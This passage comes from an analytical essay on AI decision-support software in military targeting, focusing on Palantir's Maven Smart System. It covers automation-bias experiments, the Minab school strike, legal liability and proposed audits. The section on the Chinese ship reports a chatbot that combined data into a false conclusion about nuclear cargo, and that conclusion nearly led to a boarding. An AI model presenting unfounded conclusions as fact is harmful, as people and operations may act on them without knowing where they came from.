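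Having to justify a decision should make people more careful, because they have to look for reasons. Dobos and colleagues describe an opposite pressure that psychologists call moral buffering, in which people may take less care when they can share the blame with a machine. There is little direct evidence on justification in targeting. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the nearest civilian experiment, tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's output. People who received a prompt about assumptions were less accurate than people who received none, while those who received a "what if" prompt did slightly better than people who received none. A written justification is also a weak safeguard if the same software can draft it.

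### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The report was wrong, and an analyst had used AI to help prepare it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story of 18 September based on anonymous sources. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) repeats the CNN story, so the two articles do not corroborate each other.

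*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter post that campaigns against AI targeting, gives more of CNN's detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the force. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked into the report and stopped the operation. The post's headline says the United States "almost struck" the ship, but the post describes a plan to board it.

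CNN did not name the chatbot, and the reports do not connect the incident with Palantir. If the anonymous sources are right, the case for claim 5 is much stronger in this incident than in almost any strike linked to Palantir's software, because the chatbot produced the false conclusion and the force began to act on it. Claim 6 is also plausible, because nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone suspected the cargo before the chatbot produced its conclusion.

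The officers who received the report may not have known that a chatbot had produced its main finding. If so, they were trusting a fellow analyst, and the wariness Israeli personnel showed towards software would not have protected them. Experiments that tell every participant where the advice comes from cannot measure this danger. In a large staff, a machine's guess may pass through two or three people and look like their work by the time it reaches a commander.

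### Why an approval is not by itself a check

Several people presumably had to accept the report on the ship before aircraft took off, and they could have caught the error only by consulting another source. The same is true of an officer who approves a strike. If a building has the wrong category code and the officer consults only a screen that displays that code, the approval adds no new information.

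Adding approvers helps only if they check different things. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two reviewers misses 60 percent of bad targets. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 36 percent, but if they rely on the same old record, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. Agreement between sources can also make errors harder to correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams failed to adopt correct advice rose to 64.5 percent. An officer who thinks a building is a barracks may be similarly reassured when the software agrees, even if both relied on the same database entry.

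Rare errors are also hard to catch because even a diligent reviewer's objections can be mostly wrong. In the invented campaign described earlier, 40 of 10,000 targets were mistakes. A reviewer who rejected 40 percent of the bad targets and 2 percent of the good ones would stop 16 bad strikes and about 199 good ones, so about 13 of every 14 objections would be mistaken. A hurried commander may well see the reviewer as a nuisance, even though the reviewer would be preventing two fifths of the errors.

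CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that judgement risks becoming a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Whether people have so little time in practice is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions are probably wrong, and they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a reviewer could follow the rules attentively and still approve many wrong targets, because senior officers had already decided how much error to tolerate.

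Defenders of human review can fairly reply that trained people with real authority catch errors. Someone stopped the boarding of the ship. Operators in the Army's exercises switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, and special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first models. The West Point cadets rarely gave in to wrong advice. In most of these cases, people could compare the machine's output with something they could see, and they were free to ignore it. These cases are a reason to give reviewers their own sources and the power to delay a strike, but they do not show that requiring a signature provides either.

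### From the experiment to the targeting cell

The differences between these experiments and a targeting cell bias the results in different directions. Nobody dies if a participant misidentifies an aircraft, so some participants probably take less care than an officer would and accept more bad advice. Fear of killing civilians may also make real officers more averse to software, as the Israeli results suggest. But about half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, so ignoring it was reasonable. Staff who have seen hundreds of correct detections in a row have much less reason to be suspicious.

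The most important limitation of these experiments is their simplified screens. The cadets could check the wing shapes against a guide, and the Australian trainees could see the camera or the rifle. An officer looking at a satellite image often cannot see what a building is for. The typical error with such a target is an omission, in which nothing on the screen warns that the record is old, and the aircraft experiments did not test omissions. The results therefore apply better to dynamic targets, such as a truck on a live video feed, than to fixed sites that have been on file for years.

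The participants are also younger than the officers who approve strikes, except perhaps in the Israeli study. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but it asked what shapes their trust in AI, and their answers may not match how they behave with a target on the screen. No public experiment has tested staff on MSS itself, though one would be feasible. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible false claims in a chatbot's answers and measured how far the claims influenced users' finished work. A headquarters could do the same in an exercise by planting false entries in target folders and counting how many reach the strike list.

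Based on the existing experiments, software output probably had some influence on a given strike if it reached someone with little time and no other source of information. The experiments give much less reason to assume influence where a trained officer had a live view of the target. The overreliance on AI that Bloomberg reported in the Minab strike makes influence more likely in that case.

A person who makes a wrong decision after a wrong recommendation might have made the same decision without it. If the West Point cadets were as accurate in the easier timed rounds as in practice, then when the AI was wrong, about 23 percent of them would already have had the wrong answer and another 8 percent would have switched to it. Only about a quarter of the wrong final answers would be due to the advice. In a targeting cell the share could be much higher, because an officer may have no opinion about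 a building until the software displays it. Even knowing the share would not show which individual decisions were due to the advice.

These experiments can detect influence because participants give their own answer before they see the advice. Targeting staffs could do the same for a sample of targets by having an officer record a judgement from the imagery before seeing the software's label or ranking. The log would then show whether the officer changed their mind in those cases.

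## Who can be held responsible

Blame requires showing that somebody broke a rule, so even a log of exactly when the software's advice changed a decision would not be enough to establish it. Generals, analysts, intelligence agencies and software companies are subject to quite different rules, some of which apply whether or not anyone used software.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Customary law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as binding, places much the same duty on the United States, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions to verify targets. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable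 at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations.

Courts judge commanders by the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied a version of this standard to the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had laid waste to northern Norway. It acquitted him of doing so needlessly because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to attack. An honest mistake is therefore not a breach if the staff took the precautions open to them, but an attack can be a breach even if nobody intended to hit civilians. In 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele and killed more than 50 people. The arbitrators who ruled on the claim in 2004 did not accept that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but they held it liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

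Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council in March that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions at Minab, and called for a war-crimes investigation. A failure to take precautions is much easier to support than a war crime. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary points out that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils and was visible in satellite imagery, so a check would have taken little effort. The strike also hit a site already on file, on the first day of a war whose timing Washington chose, so military staff can hardly claim they had no time to check.

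Software affects which checks are feasible. A staff that uses computer vision to compare satellite images for changes can check many more old records than one that compares them by eye, so it has less excuse for not checking. A commander who chose to strike a thousand targets in a day cannot easily excuse skipped checks by saying there were too many targets to recheck. Proving a breach of Article 57 does not require any of the seven claims, because skipping a feasible check is a breach whether the building first appeared in MSS or on a paper list.

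### The state

A state is responsible for everything its organs do, a principle the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, also makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and requires it to compensate for violations. A claimant therefore has to show only that American forces carried out the strike and that it broke a rule, regardless of whether the decisive mistake happened at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), at CENTCOM or in a program either had bought.

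Finding a court is difficult because the International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have consented. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued there, relying in part on a 1955 friendship treaty for US consent. The two countries settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The United States renounced the treaty in 2018, so Iran can no longer rely on it to bring a new case.

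Suing in American courts is no easier. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. Judges have also refused to review decisions to attack. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. Its owners sued, saying the intelligence was wrong, and in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the case raised a political question that it could not decide.

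This leaves voluntary admission and payment. In June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the authorities had not explained why the Minab school strike happened or who was responsible. Airwars reported in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility or released its findings.

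### Commanders

An officer who orders an attack on a building they know is a working school commits a war crime, unless the school has lost its protection. The statute of the International Criminal Court defines the crime as intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. An officer who believed the building was a barracks did not have that intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the crime also covers reckless attacks in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo.

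Critics often turn to command responsibility, under which a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is less useful here than it may seem, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and there is no crime if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake.

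A charge based on the commander's own conduct is more promising. Suppose a commander had read the Pentagon's low accuracy figures for Maven's models and then cut the time for checking detections. If civilians died because of a wrong detection, the commander would have taken a known risk, and a prosecutor could argue recklessness. The prosecutor would have to prove claim 5, that the software's output shaped the decision, since it would not help to show only that somebody used the software somewhere in the operation (claim 3).

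Klare describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment in which the Minab school was placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. If the final inquiry confirms the assessment, investigators should ask who decided how much supervision there would be, and that was probably not the officer on shift.

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so any prosecution would most likely be American, and the precedents suggest there would be none. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without it, and the link that should have sent it to the aircraft had failed. Investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because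 nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, with penalties that included reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted none.

### Analysts and the agencies that keep the data

The usual charge in American military law against someone below the level of command is dereliction of duty. A prosecutor must prove that the person had a duty, knew of it or should have, and failed to perform it wilfully or through neglect. An analyst who approved a target without opening the imagery could be guilty if the rules required opening it. If the headquarters let analysts approve targets in batches, an analyst who did so was acting within the rules of the job.

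Proof that the software shaped the decision can help the analyst's defence. The experiments on machine advice give some support to an officer who says the screen was their only source and it showed a barracks. Over-reliance on a machine is not a legal excuse in itself, but it is relevant to whether a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed anything wrong.

The agency that supplies the data is less directly involved in the strike, but in cases like Minab it is closer to the error. The nearest precedent is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target because it believed the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA's director dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the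 United States paid compensation.

A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to charge senior leaders "because they were provided with wrong information by officials of another agency". The committee may well have been right about the pilots and the generals, but its reasoning leaves the fault with an office whose error amounts to careless record-keeping, which is not a war crime. When a whole military relies on one database, the fault is spread even more widely, among the analysts who never updated the entry, the managers who set their priorities and the officials who cut the number of analysts.

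To hold the DIA responsible for a strike, an investigator would have to show that the record was wrong, that the agency had reason to know it, and that a correct record would have stopped the attack. The last point is the same as claim 6, but about the record instead of the software. It is often easier to prove, because neither the software nor a planner should propose a building as a military target if its category code marks it as a school.

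### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). On this view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that no one is to blame for some of the harm they do.

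Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that chooses to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that the programmers are not to blame if they warned that the system might choose wrongly, that blaming the commander is unfair because the commander could not control the choice, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody who can answer for civilian deaths, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

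MSS does not fit Sparrow's case, since a person approves each strike. Old records are also more predictable than a learning machine, because everyone in targeting knows that records go out of date and the manuals have rules about it. Sparrow's argument is stronger for language models, whose errors are harder to foresee. An officer who acts on a fluent summary may have no reason to suspect that it left out a warning, and the model's maker may never have seen that kind of document. Even then, whoever decided to let officers rely on summaries instead of the documents may be responsible.

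Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, blaming the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators and the crew, although the automation had left them confused about what was happening.

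Minab shows how easily the blame for a targeting error could fall on the operator. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime", according to Klare. Both claims may be accurate, but the statement still puts the blame on the person at the screen. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become a formality because people rely on what the machine tells them. If so, the person who signs is likely to be blamed for an error they were badly placed to prevent.

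Other writers reply that commanders remain fully answerable. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders set the conditions under which a system operates, much as they do for soldiers whose actions they cannot fully predict, and that developers and civilian leaders share responsibility for their own contributions. Kahn and colleagues' view of Lavender fits this, since they say senior officers chose how much error to accept. The reply seems right about decision-support systems, because others can examine a commander's choices about pace, staffing and the threshold for acting on a detection.

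The reply shows that somebody is answerable in principle, but in practice the Belgrade and Kunduz cases led mainly to reprimands. It also puts a heavy burden on a commander who may not know how a model's developers tested it.

### Palantir's position and its critics

Palantir says its customers own the data and make the decisions. In a 2021 blog post, *Palantir Is Not a Data Company*, it described itself as a supplier of software that customers use to manage their own information. Shyam Sankar has likewise denied that AI picks the targets, and Polly Scully has said that the military decides how far to automate. Much of this is true, since the government owns the target database and has the authority to strike.

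Critics can still argue that a vendor's design choices shape what its customers do. For example, software that displays a ten-year-old record the same way as one checked last week leaves out a warning that a careful user might want. Nobody outside the military has shown how MSS displayed the record of the Minab site, so whether it left out such a warning remains a question for Palantir.

Responsibility can also depend on default settings. One setting determines whether an analyst must open the imagery before approving a target. If Palantir ships the software with this check off and a headquarters never changes the setting, the company has made a choice with foreseeable consequences. If the check was on when the software arrived and the headquarters switched it off, the headquarters is to blame. A record of configuration changes would show which happened.

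In ordinary product law, a seller is responsible for uses it could foresee, so Palantir's marketing is relevant. Its executives boast of the use that critics fear. Sankar credits the software with more strikes a day, and Alex Karp credits it with most of the targeting in Ukraine. Because the company advertised speed, it cannot plausibly say that it never expected military staffs to move fast. The boasts don't show that the software caused any particular error.

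The critics' case is strongest where Palantir's staff work alongside the military. In the Army's exercises, its developers worked beside soldiers and heard from them when algorithms did badly. A company in that position knows how users behave and where they go wrong. Under the Polish contract, Palantir will have no access to the data or the system, so it will know much less about any Polish strike and should bear less responsibility for it. The defence that the customer decides is therefore stronger in Poland than in a headquarters where Palantir's engineers work beside the users.

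### What international standards ask of a company

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish between a company that causes or contributes to a harm and one whose products are linked to it only through a customer. A company that contributed should help to provide a remedy. One that is only linked should use its influence over the customer to prevent more harm or, if it has no influence, consider ending the relationship. Both should investigate the risks beforehand, and take extra care in a war.

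Of the seven claims, a direct link requires little more than claim 4, that the software handled the target. Contribution requires something like claim 5, plus a choice by the company that made the harm more likely. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur, relied partly on these principles when she criticised companies that work with Israel. The principles are not binding, and no court enforces them. Palantir could partly satisfy them by publishing the checks it makes before selling to an army at war, without revealing anything about a strike.

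Criminal liability for aiding and abetting has a higher bar. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a person must assist for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Other international tribunals have required that the person knew the help would assist the crime and that the help had a substantial effect on it. After the Second World War, a British military court sentenced two executives to death for supplying poison gas to the SS, knowing it would kill people in the camps. "Substantial effect" requires less than claim 6 does, so a supplier cannot escape liability by showing that the crime would have happened anyway.

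But aiding and abetting requires a crime. If the strike on Minab was an honest mistake, nobody can have aided and abetted it, however faulty the software was. The accusation makes more sense in Gaza, where critics allege deliberate or reckless attacks. But the evidence there doesn't link Palantir's software to any particular strike or show what the company's executives knew about it.

### American courts after *Hencely* and *Cisco*

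Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings in 2026 changed the legal position of military contractors, in opposite directions. The first, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, made them easier to sue. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people. The Army mainly blamed Fluor, which had failed to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a wounded soldier, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. Lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that contractors working under military command cannot face such suits in wartime. The Supreme Court reinstated it 6–3 because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

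The case depended on the government-contractor defence, which the court had created in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. In *Boyle*, a Marine pilot had drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. Under the defence, a manufacturer is not liable for a design if the United States approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about. The defence usually fails when the government bought a stock model, or when its specifications did not cover the feature that caused the harm.

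Those limits could matter to Palantir, which won its 2016 lawsuit against the Army by arguing that the Army should have considered its finished commercial product. A company that supplies a finished product will find it hard to argue that the government dictated its screen design. Palantir would have a better defence for the Maven-specific parts that the Pentagon commissioned, especially if officials had approved the exact feature at issue.

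Even so, the family of someone killed in a strike would be in a much weaker position than Hencely. The majority in *Hencely* left room to bar suits where the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision", and a decision to strike a building is the clearest example. The family would have to base its case on the product, for example on a hidden defect that misled the staff. It would then need claims 6 and 7, and Palantir would reply that the officers would have struck anyway, or that the DIA's record was to blame. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, foresaw trials in which contractors blame the military, demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders. He also feared that a court might have to apply Afghan law. The majority answered that American courts have long applied foreign law, but a case about Minab might well involve Iranian law.

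Secrecy could end such a case before a court considered any of this. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force use the state secrets privilege to withhold the accident report on a bomber crash from the widows of civilians who died in it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment. The privilege can also protect contractors. Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, allegedly planned the flights that carried CIA prisoners to places where they were tortured. The government intervened in the former prisoners' lawsuit and invoked the privilege, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. The government would probably do the same in a suit over targeting logs.

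Foreign victims used to have another route, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. From 1980 onwards, plaintiffs used it against torturers and, later, companies. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement said that Cisco had built surveillance technology that the Chinese government used to find and persecute them. Critics of Palantir, also an American company, similarly allege that governments use its software to identify the people they harm.

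On 23 June the US Supreme Court ruled that judges may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, and that without such grounds nobody can be liable for aiding a violation. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which covers torture and extrajudicial killing, does not apply to people who only help commit those acts. The votes were six to three and eight to one, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' summary, *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026). The justices did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

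The *Cisco* ruling soon undid the best-known verdict against a military contractor. In 2008, three Iraqis whom guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which supplied interrogators there. In 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel treatment, and awarded the men $14 million each. The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). On 28 August it reversed itself because of *Cisco* and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

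The men had tried to save the case by likening CACI's conduct to piracy, one of the few eighteenth-century offences for which the statute may still allow suits. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) calls the result unsurprising but sad. The judges ruled that the law no longer provided a claim. They did not overturn the jury's findings about what the company had done, so the dismissal does not vindicate CACI.

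Plaintiffs may still have other ways to sue. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026), a corporate law firm's analysis, leaves open whether they will now turn to state law, foreign law or other federal statutes. The campaign group EarthRights stresses that the decision does not bar all corporate liability. The Cisco plaintiffs are pursuing state-law claims of assault, battery and false imprisonment, and filed their arguments in September. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026) argues that they should be able to keep those claims in federal court, though its author signed a brief on their side. If they succeed, foreigners could still sue a software company for ordinary wrongs, subject to the contractor defence and the secrecy privilege.

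### Why the rules on autonomous weapons miss MSS

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive also mentions semi-autonomous weapons, which can cue and rank targets for a person, but it treats those functions as parts of a weapon. MSS does not fire weapons, so it can rank 10,000 buildings without counting as a weapon system under the directive.

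The UN talks in Geneva use the same boundary. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defines such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system is therefore excluded if a person approves the target between selection and engagement, even if that person spends four seconds on the decision. The automated strike that Palantir's representatives described to Janes would also be excluded, as long as someone still approves the target and a pilot releases the missile.

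Several provisions of the draft would be useful for decision-support systems, but they apply only to weapons that meet the definition. Under the draft, states should guard against automation bias, give operators interfaces they can understand, and train them in the system's limits. States must also have ways to investigate incidents that may break the law of war, and responsibility cannot pass to machines.

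The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts the definition but wants more limits on the weapons it covers. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because the status of other objects can change. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers for a while but be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. A former barracks presents the same hazard, and the ICRC's reasoning applies at least as well to a target list in a database as to a robot, although the working paper does not mention decision-support systems.

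The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026). At the November conference, governments agreed to start developing rules, but opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for a treaty, JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The text will probably not cover MSS.

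The omission has reasons beyond oversight. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how the two kinds of system do harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack at once, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. Decision support is also used throughout targeting, from planning to the target list to the strike, so a rule would have to cover much ordinary staff work, and a definition wide enough to include MSS might also include a spreadsheet.

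Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, begin a separate process, or take no special approach. Adding the systems to the existing talks would use the expertise already there, but could stall negotiations that took 13 years to get this far. A separate process would start from nothing. They recommend that states consider whether they need one, and that any new effort draw on the lessons about human oversight from the weapons talks.

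National law could change sooner. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps with, or materially influences, planning, target development, weapon selection or recommendations to engage, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary published in July. Material influence is close to claim 5, and the description fits MSS well. The Pentagon would still apply the policy to itself.

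### Records, audits and pauses

The most modest proposal is to record how AI was used in every strike. The record would show where the target came from, which software and model versions handled it, when somebody last verified the underlying data, and who approved it on what information. Most of this information probably exists already, so the new requirements would be to keep it and to link the strike list to the system's logs. CENTCOM told Airwars that it had no way of knowing whether a fatal strike in Iraq was among those it had announced as AI-assisted. With such a link, it could have checked.

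Records can also be unfair if they cover only the last person in the chain. A log of clicks may show that an analyst hurried, but not that a commander had set a quota or that half the team had left. An investigator with only that log would blame the analyst, creating the crumple zone that Elish described. The record should therefore include the workload, staffing and settings at the time, and the names of those who chose them.

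The usual objection is that logs would reveal sources, methods and weaknesses in the models that an enemy could exploit, such as failure to detect targets in snow. That is a good reason to keep raw logs classified, but not a good reason to avoid keeping them or to withhold them from investigators with clearances. The Pentagon published more than 3,000 redacted pages on the Kunduz hospital attack about seven months after it happened, while American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan. It could also publish yearly totals of AI-assisted strikes and the civilian harm they caused without describing individual strikes.

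At present, the people who bought the software would also be the ones to judge it. An independent audit would address that. Auditors could sample target files, test the models on old imagery and check whether the display warns of stale records. The Pentagon has its own office for operational testing, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. An inspector general or Congress's audit agency would be more independent of the programme. Neither could do much with a vendor's code unless the contract gave the government a right to inspect it, which the government should ask for before it places its next order.

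The most demanding proposal comes from the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, which says credible evidence of grave harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The commentary borrows from software engineering, where a team that has used up its "error budget" of permitted failures stops new releases until it has fixed the problem. The Red Cross has made a milder recommendation, that armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

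The comparison does not justify everything proposed in the commentary. A team that has exhausted its error budget stops changing the service, but usually keeps it running. The military equivalent would be to stop adding functions and users to MSS, which would cause fairly little disruption. Suspending the system would be far more disruptive, because Maven supported almost all the American strikes on Iran. Staffs would have to stop striking or return to older programs that have their own errors and read the same database. If the fault lay in the DIA's record, switching off MSS would not correct that record.

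The other objection, that a pause would slow operations, has some force. A halt in the first week of a war could get soldiers killed, and an enemy might stage or exaggerate civilian deaths to force one. The trigger also has to be chosen carefully. At the invented error rate used earlier, 0.4 percent, the 13,000 targets in Iran would have included 52 errors in 38 days, more than one a day, so a pause after every error would amount to a ban. A rule that applied only when an error killed, say, ten or more civilians would take effect much less often, but it would give commands a reason to count the dead slowly. Outside evidence, such as the lists of names that Airwars compiles, would therefore have to be enough to trigger a pause.

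A narrower pause avoids most of these drawbacks. After a strike like the one on Minab, a command could stop attacking fixed sites whose records nobody had verified since a certain date, and keep striking targets that drones were watching live. Staff would recheck the old records and return each site to the target list once they had cleared it. This would slow only the part of the campaign where the error arose, and a fixed site that has been in the database for years will usually still be there a week later.
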